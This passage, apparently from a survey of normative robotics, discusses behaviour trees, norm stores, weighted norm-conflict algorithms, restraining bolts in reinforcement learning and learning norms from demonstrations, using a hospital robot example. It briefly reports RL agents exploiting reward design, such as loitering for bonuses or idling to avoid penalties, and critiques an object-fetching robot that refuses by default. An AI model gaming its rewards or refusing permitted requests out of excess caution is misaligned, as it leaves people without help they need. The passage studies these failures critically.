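At tick 2 the guard fails, and so does the exception. The fallback starts "wait by the door", which returns running. The sequence passes this status on and halts "drive to the bedside", so the robot backs into the corridor. If the tree ticks ten times a second and the robot moves at half a metre per second, the robot travels at most five centimetres between ticks. Detecting from camera images that an examination has begun could easily take longer than the tenth of a second between ticks.

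The table shows what should happen, but in practice the robot might stop in the doorway and stay there. As in the earlier delivery tree, the old action may halt only after the new one has started, so "drive to the bedside" may cancel the destination that "wait by the door" has just set. The waiting action still returns running, so nothing in the tree shows that the robot is in the doctor's way. The designer can avoid this by having each action cancel only destinations it set itself. Ghiorzi and Tacchella (2024) observe that the details of halting are not well defined, and offer an informal definition of tree execution that stays close to an actual implementation.

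The robot can also get stuck in a loop if its waiting place is too far down the corridor. If the condition "at the door or inside?" fails there, the robot will drive back to the door, find the examination still in progress, return to its waiting place, and repeat this until the doctor leaves.

Tick 4 contains a subtler mistake. The entry "knocked" on the blackboard dates from before the examination, so the robot drives in without knocking again. The branch for apologies reads the same entry, so the robot does not apologise either. A solution is for "wait by the door" to delete the entry, along with "announced", once the robot has reached its waiting place. Letting the entry expire after a minute would make things worse, because a robot that spent two minutes at the bedside would then apologise for not having knocked. Whether a robot should resume or restart after an interruption is a general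 question for behaviour trees. *To Resume or Not to Resume* (American Control Conference, 2021), cited in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026), proposes an extension to address it.

### Where to put a guard

In this tree, the examination guard covers every node to its right in the same sequence. The robot can still collect tablets from the pharmacy during an examination, because the nodes for that task are to the left of the guard. It must interrupt a handover, which is to the right.

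If a more cautious designer put the guard at the root, an examination in room 12 would stop the robot from fetching tablets three floors below or driving to its charger. The robot couldn't even leave the doorway, because "wait by the door" would be under the guard too.

The alternative is to guard each action separately. If 20 of the robot's actions can take it into a patient's room and five prohibitions apply to each, the tree needs 100 guards. Libraries let a designer define a guard once and refer to it in many places, which saves editing when the norm changes. Someone must still insert every reference, and a missing guard goes unnoticed until the robot breaks the norm, for example by interrupting an examination.

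Some norms have no good position in the tree. "Say nothing about the medication in front of visitors" applies to every action that involves speech, and these actions are scattered across the tree. A single guard that covered them all would also cover actions that don't involve speech. Programmers have the same difficulty with security checks and logging, which they call cross-cutting concerns.

This weakens one of the main arguments for behaviour trees. Colledanchise and Ögren quote roboticists at Carnegie Mellon who value being able to reuse a behaviour without specifying how it relates to whatever comes next. Suppose a designer copies "be at the bedside" into a new tree for serving lunch. The examination guard was next to that branch, not inside it, so the lunch robot has no such guard. Including the guard in the branch would fix this, but the delivery tree would then check it twice.

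### What left-to-right order can express

A designer can rank norms in a behaviour tree by placing stronger ones further to the left, so that the tick reaches them first. However, the tree has no number for a norm's strength, so it cannot represent how much stronger one norm is than another, or whether several weak norms together outweigh a strong one.

The left-to-right order that ranks the norms also has to represent the order in which things happen. "Knock" comes before "be at the bedside" because the robot should knock first, and it would come first even if knocking hardly mattered. Confidentiality is probably one of the strongest norms on the ward, but the robot mostly needs to check it at the handover, near the right-hand end of the tree. If the designer moves "no visitors present?" to the far left to reflect its importance, a visitor at the bedside will keep the robot from setting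 out for the pharmacy.

The order is also fixed when the designer writes the tree, but a norm's strength depends on the context. At noon, announcing yourself may matter more than being quiet, while at three in the morning it may matter less. To represent both, the designer needs a day branch and a night branch with the same nodes in a different order. A ward would need only a few such orders, but each adds another copy of the nodes to keep up to date.

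### Forbidden or impossible

Colledanchise and Ögren compare the transitions of a state machine to the Goto statement, a command in early programming languages that made a program jump to another place in its code. Edsger Dijkstra criticised Goto because it made messy programs easy to write. Behaviour trees work more like function calls, where control always returns to the caller. A child returns success, failure or running to its parent, which needs no other information about the child. This makes subtrees easy to exchange, but three statuses are too few for norms.

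Suppose room 12 has a second entrance through a shared bathroom. A sensible designer might write a fallback with "enter by the main door" and then "enter through the bathroom", in case the main door is jammed. If the examination guard is on the main door alone, it fails during an examination, the fallback moves on to the second option, and the robot enters through the bathroom while the examination is under way. This happens because a fallback tries the next option after any failure, and the prohibition returns the same status as a jammed door.

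Retries fail in a similar way. A *max-N-tries* decorator, as Colledanchise and Ögren describe it, lets its child fail N times and then returns failure without ticking it again. With N = 3 and ten ticks a second, a guard that fails because an examination is under way uses up all three attempts in less than a third of a second. The robot then abandons the delivery permanently, although the examination would have ended in ten minutes.

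The delivery tree above avoids both problems because "wait by the door" returns running, so the guard's failure never propagates beyond its own fallback. This works where waiting is the right response, but it does not help with a norm that forbids an action altogether, such as giving a patient someone else's tablets.

Designers could add a fourth status, "not permitted", which a sequence would pass upwards. It is less clear what a fallback should do. If the robot may not enter, going through the bathroom is an evasion, whereas handing the tablets to a nurse is a good solution, and a fallback could not distinguish the two from the status alone. Designers would also have to specify what a decorator that swaps success and failure does with "not permitted". *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) examines trees in terms of two principles,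 reactiveness and modularity. A fourth status preserves reactiveness but reduces modularity somewhat, because existing subtrees would need changes to fit.

People also want to extend behaviour trees for reasons other than norms. Biggar and Shames (2024), in *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents*, write that the simple model has become limiting as its use has grown, and that there is a push to turn behaviour trees into a programming language in their own right. They propose a design for such a language that keeps modularity and reactiveness central.

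### Prevalence and community

A condition node checks whether something is true now, so a behaviour tree has no obvious place for a prevalence figure such as "80% of the staff knock". A designer could use prevalence when writing the tree, for instance by including only norms that more than half the ward follows. The finished tree would then contain "knock" but not the 80%, so the robot would have no figure to update if the staff stopped knocking.

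Norms that vary by community cause a similar problem. A robot that serves two wards could have the condition "on ward A?" above one complete set of norms and "on ward B?" above another. If the wards differ only in whether people knock, nearly all of the second set duplicates the first.

The tree above also fails the earlier test of whether a robot acts *because* of a norm, since it contains no stored demand that could be changed. The robot knocks, waits and apologises at the right moments, but it is only conforming to the norms. To pass the test, the tree's nodes would have to read stored norm records.

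### Norm records on the blackboard

The simplest place is the blackboard, the memory that all nodes share. At the start of each tick, a program finds the norm records that match the current context and writes a verdict for each action:

```
enter room 12
  verdict:    forbidden
  demand:     -0.8
  prevalence: 0.95
  community:  the ward
  reason:     examination in progress
```

The guard "no examination?" then becomes "allowed to enter?", which reads the verdict. If the designer treats everything below −0.5 as forbidden and someone changes the demand to −0.1, the robot goes in. It now passes the test. Any node that handles a failure can also read the reason, so a fallback can skip the bathroom door and try the nurse.

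If the program rewrites the verdicts in the middle of a tick, a guard on the left of the tree may read the norms for a delivery and a guard on the right may read the norms for an examination. The robot should therefore take one snapshot of the verdicts per tick and use it throughout that tick.

Blackboard entries don't remove the need for the 100 guards, because each action still needs a node that reads the verdict. They also make trees harder to read, because the tree no longer shows when the robot will enter. A subtree copied to another robot will work only if that robot writes the same entries under the same names. As the outdated "knocked" entry shows, even a shared memory that holds a single fact can easily cause errors.

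### Utility nodes

Colledanchise and Ögren describe utility trees as an extension of behaviour trees. In a utility tree, each child of a special fallback node has a number for how desirable it currently is, and the node ticks the child with the highest number first. Norms could be used to set these numbers. At the door of room 12, the robot might wait, enter quietly or give the tablets to a nurse, and the order of these options could change with the hour and the urgency of the medication. The designer would no longer need separate branches for day and night, and the choice could depend on how strong each consideration is as well as how the considerations rank.

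Choosing branches by score has practical drawbacks. If waiting scores 0.42 and finding a nurse 0.40, and sensor noise moves each score by 0.05, the robot may switch between them several times a second and roll back and forth in the corridor. A common remedy is to switch only when another option scores higher by some margin, say 0.1. The designer also needs a rule for scoring whole branches. Adding up the scores of a sequence's steps will favour a long branch full of small courtesies over a short one that does the important thing, while using only the lowest step score gives no credit for the courtesies.

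A utility node also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any norm. That seems right for a norm about how loudly the robot speaks, but not for the norm against giving one patient's tablets to another, however late the robot is. A tree can combine the two constructions, using ordinary guards for the few prohibitions that should always hold and utility nodes to choose among the remaining options.

### A norm store outside the tree

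The robot can also keep its norms in a separate program that the tree queries. Fisher and Hindriks argue for this separation in software agents generally, because an agent may enter a social context that its designers did not know about and can adapt only if it receives the norms there as explicit rules. The hospital robot is in this position whenever the hospital lends it to another ward.

*Policy-Driven Behavior Trees* (Van der Kwast, 2018) describes a system built around a policy engine from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The robot searches a simulated 3D house. Its behaviour tree runs in Unity, a platform for making games, and its policies are rules in a program called Drools. The policy engine passes information between the two. It also contains an ontology, a structured list of kinds of things, that lets the robot infer that a weapon is a dangerous object. Some policies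 resolve conflicts by overruling those issued earlier.

The aim was to let people, including non-programmers, create and change the robot's behaviour while it is running. Van der Kwast developed the scenario with domain experts and used a simulation run to show that the policies and the tree work together, which is good evidence that connecting them is feasible. A study with non-experts would be needed to find out whether they write sensible policies this way. The policies serve a search mission, and nothing suggests that they record how strongly a community demands something or how many people do it.

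For the hospital robot, a norm store could remove the need for copied guards. Every action node in a library is built on the same template, so the designer could put a single check there. At each tick, the check would query the store to find out whether the action is allowed. A new prohibition would then apply to all 20 actions without changes to the tree.

The check works only if the store can match an action to a norm. Suppose, for example, that the norm forbids "enter the room" but the action is "drive to the bedside". Someone has to declare that driving to the bedside counts as entering the room when the robot starts outside it, much as a weapon is declared a dangerous object in van der Kwast's ontology. Side effects are harder to list. The same drive may also count as making noise, blocking the doorway and waking the patient.

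Prescriptions are harder to accommodate because they can require new actions. A store can block an action already in the tree, but a new norm to disinfect the wheels before entering requires the tree to run an additional action at the right time. The template could query the store for the steps required before each action and run those first. A branch near the root could handle duties not tied to another action, such as reporting a wet floor. In both cases, the robot must already have the necessary skill.

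Fisher and Hindriks describe aborting execution to avoid violating a norm as a weak form of compliance. A norm store that can only veto actions gives the robot little more than this. The robot will not enter during an examination, but it may stop in the doorway, so it still needs the instruction to wait by the door. The designer must also decide what the robot does if the store stops responding. Forbidding every action would strand the robot, while allowing every action would suspend the norms during a fault. It seems a reasonable compromise for the robot to keep applying the store's last decisions for a few seconds and then drive to a safe place.

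### An ethical tree for fetching objects

Behaviour trees for norm-like rules exist, but the evidence for them is thin. *Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang et al., 2024) describes one designed for a home robot that has to decide which objects to fetch for whom. The robot should not, for example, bring a pocket knife to a five-year-old.

The tree runs once for each request. It first collects the identity and emotional state of the person, the last object they requested and facts about the surroundings, and stores these on the blackboard. A series of fallback nodes then checks five policies:

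| Policy | What the robot checks |
|---|---|
| Object ordering | whether someone recently requested a dangerous object (30-minute cool-down) or a mind-altering one (four hours) |
| Emotion | how positive or negative the person's emotion is, and how intense |
| Object category | who may have this type of object |
| Personal | whether the object is reserved for somebody |
| Context | the person's age, allergies and intended use, and whether an adult is present |

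If the robot finds a violation, the tick moves on to a node that declines the request. The robot fetches the object only if all the policies are satisfied. It usually won't give a knife or strong medicine to someone in the "red zone" of extreme anger. For someone in an "orange zone", which includes deep sadness, it makes additional checks because of the risk of suicide.

These policies are mostly prohibitions with guards, and they run into the problem with failure described above. If the refusal node returned success, an ordinary sequence would continue and the robot would fetch the knife after refusing to. The node therefore has to return failure, the same status as when the robot cannot find the knife. The description of the design also includes no second check when the robot comes back, so a person who was calm when asking but furious five minutes later would presumably still get the object.

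Tuttösí and colleagues chose to err on the side of caution, reasoning that the average user can fetch the object themselves. But they also say such robots could help people with impaired mobility, for whom a refusal is much more serious. On a ward, it could mean a missed dose. A refusal also restarts the cool-down, so a patient in pain who asks for a tablet too early may have to wait longer for it.

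Tuttösí and colleagues evaluate the design by discussing its advantages and limits. They explain how one could test the tree in simulation and on a real robot, but report no trials. The designers chose the policies without asking a community what it demands, and assigned none of them a strength. Tuttösí and colleagues consider decisions particularly difficult when fetching something would be neither dangerous nor illegal but still morally wrong. Many norms on a hospital ward concern such cases.

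### Culturally sensitive robots in Africa

*Behavior Trees for Culturally Sensitive Social Robots*, by Jimoh, Equbay and colleagues, describes the approach of the Culturally Sensitive Social Robotics for Africa (CSSR4Africa) project at Carnegie Mellon University Africa in Kigali. The project starts from what a particular community expects. The researchers want to build a database of cultural knowledge and integrate its norms into behaviour trees, so that robots can adapt to different cultures.

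The first mission is a tour of a laboratory. A designer draws the tree in Groot2, a graphical editor, and exports it as a text file. A program based on BehaviorTree.CPP reads the file and sends commands to the rest of the robot's software. Because the mission is in a separate file, someone can change the tour without rewriting the program. The database could likewise keep norms separate from the tour, so that one tour could serve visitors from several cultures.

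Jimoh and colleagues' preliminary results come from a simulation of the tour that used stubs, or simple stand-ins, for unfinished parts of the software. The simulation left out the cultural knowledge, so it tested only the part of the system that resembles any other behaviour tree. It did not show how the tour would use the database to choose a greeting, which may suit one visitor and offend another.

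## Deciding when norms conflict

At three in the morning, the patient in room 12 asks the hospital robot a long question about her tablets. According to the example records, the robot should answer (+0.6), be quiet (+0.4) and be efficient (+0.3). It cannot do all three, because a proper answer makes noise and takes time.

| Option | Norms broken | Total demand broken | Strongest norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
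| Answer | be quiet, be efficient | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Stay silent | answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that minimises total violation stays silent, while one that puts the strongest norm first answers. The same ward norms can therefore lead to different behaviour, so the designer also has to choose a rule for comparing violations.

### Four rules for choosing

Under strict priority, the robot ranks its norms and keeps the options that do best on the highest-ranked one. If several options tie, it compares them on the next norm, and so on down the ranking. If the highest-ranked norm is to answer and only one option satisfies it, the robot answers, even if doing so breaks fifty lower-ranked norms.

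The rule of least total cost adds up the costs of the norms that each option breaks, so several weak norms can outweigh a strong one. The result therefore depends on how the designer has divided up the norms. Without "be efficient", answering costs only 0.4 and the robot speaks. If the designer keeps "be efficient" but splits "be quiet" into "speak softly" and "let the other patients sleep", at 0.4 each, the cost of answering rises from 0.7 to 1.1, although the ward's requirements have not changed.

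Explicit exceptions settle a conflict in advance. Malle and colleagues regard "be quiet" and "answer the question" as only superficially contradictory, because the second norm applies in a narrower context, when a patient has asked something. If the designer suspends "be quiet" in that context, the robot answers without calculating anything. This works only for conflicts that somebody foresaw, and an exception written with the afternoon in mind may not suit other times of day.

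The robot can also ask a supervisor. Malle and colleagues suggest that it must consult someone before trading norms off if a demand falls below a threshold, such as 0.5. On a scale from −1 to +1, that would require approval for every prohibition and every weak prescription but not for strong prescriptions, so they may have meant −0.5. With that threshold, the robot would ask before entering during an examination (−0.8) but decide the night question itself.

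The robot would also have reason to ask when the result is close. If each demand is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the penalty is between 0.5 and 0.9 for answering and between 0.5 and 0.7 for silence, so the robot cannot tell which is lower. But the patient gets no answer while the robot waits for the night nurse, so the robot still needs one of the other rules in the meantime.

### What a fallback node decides

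In a behaviour tree, the designer might handle the question like this:

```
Fallback: respond to the question
├─ Action: answer
└─ Action: stay silent
```

An ordinary fallback encodes strict priority. It ticks "answer" first and ticks "stay silent" only if answering fails, for instance because the robot doesn't know the answer. However, the fallback ranks options rather than norms. The designer resolved the conflict while drawing the tree, which doesn't represent the three demands. If the ward raised the demand for quiet to 0.9 after complaints, strict priority among the norms would require silence, but with this tree the robot would still answer.

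A utility node would compare the options each time. If an option's score is the total demand of the norms it breaks, made negative, answering scores −0.7 and silence −0.6, so the node ticks "stay silent" first. If the demand for quiet falls to 0.2 during the day, answering scores −0.5 and the robot answers. The designer could instead score each option by only the strongest norm it breaks. At night, answering would then score −0.4 and silence −0.6, so the robot would answer.

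People would probably find a third option, such as whispering a short reply and promising the rest in the morning. The designer can add this option as another child node, but it is hard to score because the records mark each norm as either kept or broken, so a whisper counts as breaking "be quiet" as much as a shout does. One way to introduce degrees is to measure how long each violation lasts.

### Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm

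Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, proposed an algorithm that suspends as few norms as possible, for as short a time as possible, and gives more weight to the important ones. They state norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic from single moments to sequences of time steps. It adds four operators:

| Formula | Meaning | Example on the ward |
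|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step | X quiet: the robot is quiet at the next step |
| F p | p is true at some future step | F answered: the robot answers sooner or later |
| G p | p is true at every step | G(examination → ¬inside): the robot is never inside during an examination |
| p U q | p is true until q is | ¬inside U knocked: the robot stays out until it has knocked |

The algorithm needs a list of norms and a model of the world. Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is a positive weight and φ is an LTL formula that the robot should make true. The formula includes the norm's context and uses "not" to express a prohibition. Nothing in the pair represents prevalence or community. The model is a Markov decision process without rewards, with labels for the facts that hold in each state.

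Earlier planners of this kind maximised the probability of satisfying every formula. When norms conflict, that probability is zero whatever the robot does, so all plans tie. Kasenberg and Scheutz break the tie as follows:

1. The program translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels at each step and tracks whether the norm is still on course.
2. It combines the automata with the model, so that each state also records the progress of every norm.
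3. At each step, the robot chooses an action and, for every norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays where it was, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
4. The program finds the parts of the combined model in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying the formulas, apart from the steps it skips. It then computes the cheapest way to get there and stay there.

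The cost of a whole course of action is:

```
violation cost = sum over all steps t of
                 γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)
```

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later violations count for less. The output is a policy that gives, for every state, the actions with the lowest discounted total of violations. If several actions tie, another program can choose among them to pursue the robot's task.

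### The night question with time included

How the designer writes the formula for "answer" can matter as much as its weight. Suppose each step lasts one second, γ is 0.99, and a full answer takes ten seconds. Breaking "be quiet" and "be efficient" for all ten seconds gives a total penalty of about 6.7.

The same three demands lead to different behaviour depending on how the formula expresses the duty to answer. If it requires only that every question be answered eventually, the robot can wait until morning, when it no longer has to be quiet and the discount has reduced the penalty for the lost time to almost nothing. If it sets a deadline of one minute, the robot can suspend the norm for a single step at a penalty of 0.6, so it says nothing. If it requires the robot to be answering at every step while a question is open, a minute of silence carries a penalty of about 27, so the robot answers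 at once.

### Tests with a vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who moves between them. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking to people who are speaking, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 to preventing injuries.

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative |
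|---|---|---|---|
| New messes keep appearing | cleans, and stops only to recharge | not reported | run out of battery and never clean again |
| A puddle that would damage the robot is drying up | waits | 2.97 | vacuum it: 200 |
| Broken glass could injure the person | vacuums it up and suffers damage | 200 | leave it for one step: at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | interrupts to give a warning, then leaves the glass | 103.96 | vacuum it: 200 |

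In the phone case, the robot breaks a minor norm now to prevent something worse later. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) describe the same kind of decision in software agents. A utility node that scores only the immediate violations would not account for the later outcome unless the designer also programmed a prediction of what happens next.

The last result also depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with norms. Of the 103.96, about 4 is for the interruption and 100 is for leaving the room dirty forever. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, a permanently dirty room would add 200, and the robot would damage itself to remove the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, but the alternatives they consider also have problems. A fixed time horizon neglects the long term just as much, and averaging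 the penalty per step would give temporary violations no weight.

These tests show that the algorithm finds the option that violates the norms least, given the weights assigned to them. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves and did not compare the robot's choices with human judgements.

As in Krishnamoorthy's planning problems, the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms, so a hospital robot would have to plan with only the few that apply in its current context. If each norm's automaton has three states, five norms multiply the number of states by up to 243 and the number of choices at each step by 32. The algorithm also assumes that the robot knows how likely each action is to lead to each result, and these probabilities are rarely available on a hospital ward.

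Even so, Malle and colleagues cited the algorithm in 2019 as an example of how a robot could use graded demand, because it penalizes a violation more heavily the stronger the norm is and the longer the violation lasts.

### Demand strength as a common currency

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's design, a separate program can pursue the robot's task once the norms have narrowed down the actions. In their 2020 proposal, Malle and colleagues instead measure norms and task efficiency on the same scale, demand strength, so "be efficient" has its own demand strength of 0.3.

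In the night question, an efficiency weight of 0.3 tips the total towards silence. At 0.1, the total against answering would be 0.5 and the robot would speak. Whether the patient gets an answer therefore depends on how much the ward cares about a fast robot. That is uncomfortable, but a robot that traded speed against courtesy in units of reward would make the same kind of decision, and the staff would find it harder to see and correct.

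Malle and colleagues propose penalizing the robot for violating norms but not rewarding it for complying. At any moment, a robot is complying with countless prohibitions, such as those against all the ways it could crash into things, so rewarding compliance would give it endless rewards. They had not fully tested the proposal when they published it, but researchers in reinforcement learning have since encountered the problem it was meant to avoid.

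### Restraining bolts

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, adds rules to this training. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can learn its own task while following, as far as possible, a separate set of rules written as formulas in a version of LTL for finite sequences. Each formula has its own reward.

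Rewards of this kind can backfire when a norm is conditional. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated merchant that earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells. The merchant also gets a bonus for every step at which it isn't breaking a ban on taking wood from trees, even when no tree is nearby. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must exceed 103.1 points to make obeying the ban worthwhile. But it must also be below 60.0 points, or the merchant does better by loitering among bandits than by going to market, so no bonus meets both conditions.

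Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead. This stops the loitering for bonuses, but a program can also avoid punishment by doing nothing. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, describes a later experiment with a merchant whose only norm was a ban on dangerous areas. The way to market led through one, so the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. A hospital robot that never leaves its charger breaks no prohibitions either. In the scheme of Malle and colleagues, prescriptions such as "be efficient" penalise idleness.

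The same arithmetic can handle exceptions. The 2024 merchant loses 100 points for taking wood but gets 100 back if it has none, so it takes wood once and then stops. On the ward, a call from the doctor could likewise cancel the penalty for entering during an examination.

### Punishing the second violation separately

Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example of a contrary-to-duty norm. A driver should keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

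If a designer joins the two rules into one formula, breaking the first makes the whole formula false, and nothing the car does afterwards can make it true again. The program then has no incentive to slow down. A normative restraining bolt gives each rule its own violation formula and its own punishment, so breaking the second rule is still punished after the car has broken the first.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a "pacifist" merchant. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. The map forced it through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods as the second norm required. It then avoided the next dangerous area, although it could have gathered more resources by going through.

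The program also has to reset each norm after a violation. Otherwise, once the merchant had incurred the punishment for entering one dangerous area, entering the second would add no further punishment.

The hospital robot could receive one punishment for entering without knocking and another for then failing to apologise. Chisholm's puzzle does not arise, because the robot never derives one norm from the other. But the first punishment must on its own outweigh the benefit of saving time, or the robot may learn to enter without knocking and then apologise at every door.

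### Can demand strengths be added?

Adding demands assumes that the numbers measure amounts. Malle and colleagues found that people agree on the order of demand terms, but an order doesn't determine amounts. Suppose another survey puts "answer" at 0.8 and leaves the other two norms unchanged. The order stays the same, but silence now violates a demand of 0.8, while answering violates two demands that total 0.7, so the robot answers. Strict priority gives the same decision with both sets of numbers.

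One reply is that the designer can measure the amounts by asking people about combinations. If the night staff say that the robot should answer despite the noise and the delay, the demand for answering must exceed the other two combined, and the designer can adjust the records. Enough such comparisons would narrow the numbers down, provided that people's judgements are additive. They may not be, since someone might regard noise and delay together as hardly worse than noise alone.

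Another approach is to rank the norms first and compute the punishments from the ranking. The later method of Neufeld and colleagues treats each norm as a separate objective for the program and calculates the smallest punishments that make the program follow the ranking strictly. This avoids guesswork, but the size of a punishment doesn't show how highly its norm ranks. In one test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The method set the punishment at 15.5 for breaking the top norm and 57.5 for breaking the second, probably because the merchant already had good reasons to go to the market, while the dangerous areas led to extra resources.

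Punishments computed for one ward might therefore fail on another where the robot has different incentives to break the norms. The calculation is also slow, taking about two and a half hours for those two norms on a small grid.

### Prohibitions without a price

Some prohibitions, such as the one against giving a patient someone else's tablets, seem to allow no trade-offs. Adding up the weights of broken norms would not protect this prohibition, even if it had a weight of −1. An option that breaks "announce yourself", "be quiet" and "be efficient" scores −1.2, so the robot would give out the wrong tablets to avoid three minor breaches. Similarly, a person who would disclose a diagnosis if it saved enough time has arguably misunderstood confidentiality, even if they would only do it to save a great deal of time.

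A large enough weight on injury can stop the other norms from outweighing it. In the vacuum-cleaning tests, the discount limits the total cost of breaking any norm to 100 times its weight, so breaking the other three norms forever would cost at most 20,600, about half the cost of one immediate injury. The robot would therefore never accept a certain injury now to uphold those norms, but it would accept a one-in-a-million risk of injury, which costs 0.04, to clean a room. That seems right, since hospitals accept similar risks when they allow trolleys in corridors.

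Strict priority works badly when some risk of breaking the top norm is unavoidable. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that a program may then ignore its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk slightly. For example, a hospital robot with "never injure anyone" as its top norm might stay still. In their Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues used a "fuzzy" priority, under which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

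A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by absolutely forbidding only certain *actions*. No moving robot can guarantee that it will never injure anyone, so the norm against injury needs a very high penalty. But the robot can always obey "do not hand over tablets unless the wristband matches" by keeping the tablets, so an ordinary guard suits this norm. If the wristband is missing and the patient needs the dose now, the robot should keep the tablets and call a nurse.

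## Learning norms and revising them

Every rule for settling conflicts compares the strengths of demands, and so far the designer has supplied those strengths. On a real ward, they have to come from the staff and patients, whose customs differ between floors and change over time. The robot therefore has to learn which actions belong to which contexts, how strongly people demand them and how many people comply, and later correct these estimates.

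### Four kinds of evidence

In 2019, Malle and colleagues sorted the evidence for norms into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and social approval or disapproval.

| Evidence | On the ward | What it reveals about demand | What it reveals about prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a nurse says that staff are "expected" to knock | the strength of the word she chooses | something, if she adds that everybody does it |
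| Behaviour | most people knock | a hint, since people tend to follow strong norms more consistently | a good estimate for prescriptions, a poor one for prohibitions |
| Consequences | porters wait at a door although they are in a hurry | that a demand probably exists | nothing directly |
| Approval or disapproval | a nurse scolds a visitor who walks straight in | the intensity of the reaction | little |

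Instructions are the most direct evidence of norms, but people seldom state their norms aloud or put them on signs. Instructions also leave out most of the context. For example, a nurse who tells a robot to knock will probably not say what to do if the door is open.

Praise is rare too, because people mostly give it to those who do more than a norm requires. A porter who stays out of an examination, for example, isn't praised for it. Disapproval is more informative, but people express it only when somebody breaks the norm. A ward where everyone behaves well would otherwise be the best place to train a robot, but the robot would have the fewest rebukes to learn from there.

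### What watching leaves out

Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could notice. A robot that watched room 12 for a week would see that nobody entered during examinations and nobody juggled in the corridor, but it could not tell from this alone which of the two was prohibited.

A robot that learns norms by watching people can also mistake shared desires for norms. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. One clue is that people vary much more in how they eat ice cream than in how they queue. Another is that they queue even though everyone would rather order immediately, so something other than desire must keep them in line.

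The porters who all take the east lift show why the robot needs both clues. Their behaviour is uniform, but if the east lift is faster, they sacrifice nothing by taking it. To detect a sacrifice, the robot would have to work out what the porters want and what they gave up. In 2019, Malle and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could do this.

They had further objections to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Without additions, it cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community. It also does not account for people's roles, so a robot watching a classroom might conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the norms the students follow.

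### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

One way to get prohibitions out of observation is to assume that whatever people never do is forbidden. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner on this assumption. It watches demonstrations of a task by agents that follow the norms, and labels the actions in each state as follows:

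1. When it first sees an action in a state, it records the action as obligatory there.
2. If a later demonstration contains a different action in the same state, it records both as permitted.
3. It treats every other action in that state as forbidden, unless it receives an instruction or evidence to the contrary.

If the robot sees a porter turn left at the linen cupboard, it treats turning left as obligatory until it sees a second porter turn right. It then treats both turns as permitted. When the robot later practises through reinforcement learning, it tries only permitted actions.

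Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket whose norms included bans on shoplifting, blocking the exit and bumping into people. In the first task, the learner had to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions (80%) where it needed to decide. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of practice and broke no norms. An ordinary learner that lost points for violations needed about 1,500 rounds to do well, and inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours to recover a reward function for this task alone.

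The speed comparison favours the method, because the demonstrations came from an agent that had already practised for 2,500 rounds with penalties for violations. This would matter less on a ward, where the staff already know the norms. A trained agent also tends to repeat the same move in each position, so most of the 278 "obligations" are probably just good routes to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their learner can misclassify the best action as obligatory.

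The labels do not record how strongly a norm is demanded or how many people follow it. If 999 nurses knock and one walks in without knocking, the method labels both actions as permitted, even if the exception was a lapse or an emergency. The method also assumes that every action has its intended effect. If a trolley bumped the robot into a position that no demonstrator had visited, every action there would count as forbidden, including the one that would move the robot out of that position.

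A second algorithm extracts norms that don't depend on exact positions. It compares demonstrations, finds the places they have in common, and records what changed from each shared place to the next. It inferred from two shopping trips with different lists that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These norms could also apply in a shop with a different layout. Two trips are little evidence, however. If both demonstrators on a ward happened to pick up a clipboard, the robot would infer that every delivery requires one.

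### Learning from sanctions

Sanctions can reveal a prohibition that demonstrations leave out. The benchmark *NormGym* measures how well agents use sanctions. The agent is a newcomer among five to nine simulated people on a grid laid out as, for example, a café or a post office. The 50 hidden norms include rules that forbid an area, require a rhythm of moving and waiting, prescribe a zigzag queue, or reserve seats for one group. Every forbidden move is possible, but a red cross marks the offender for one step.

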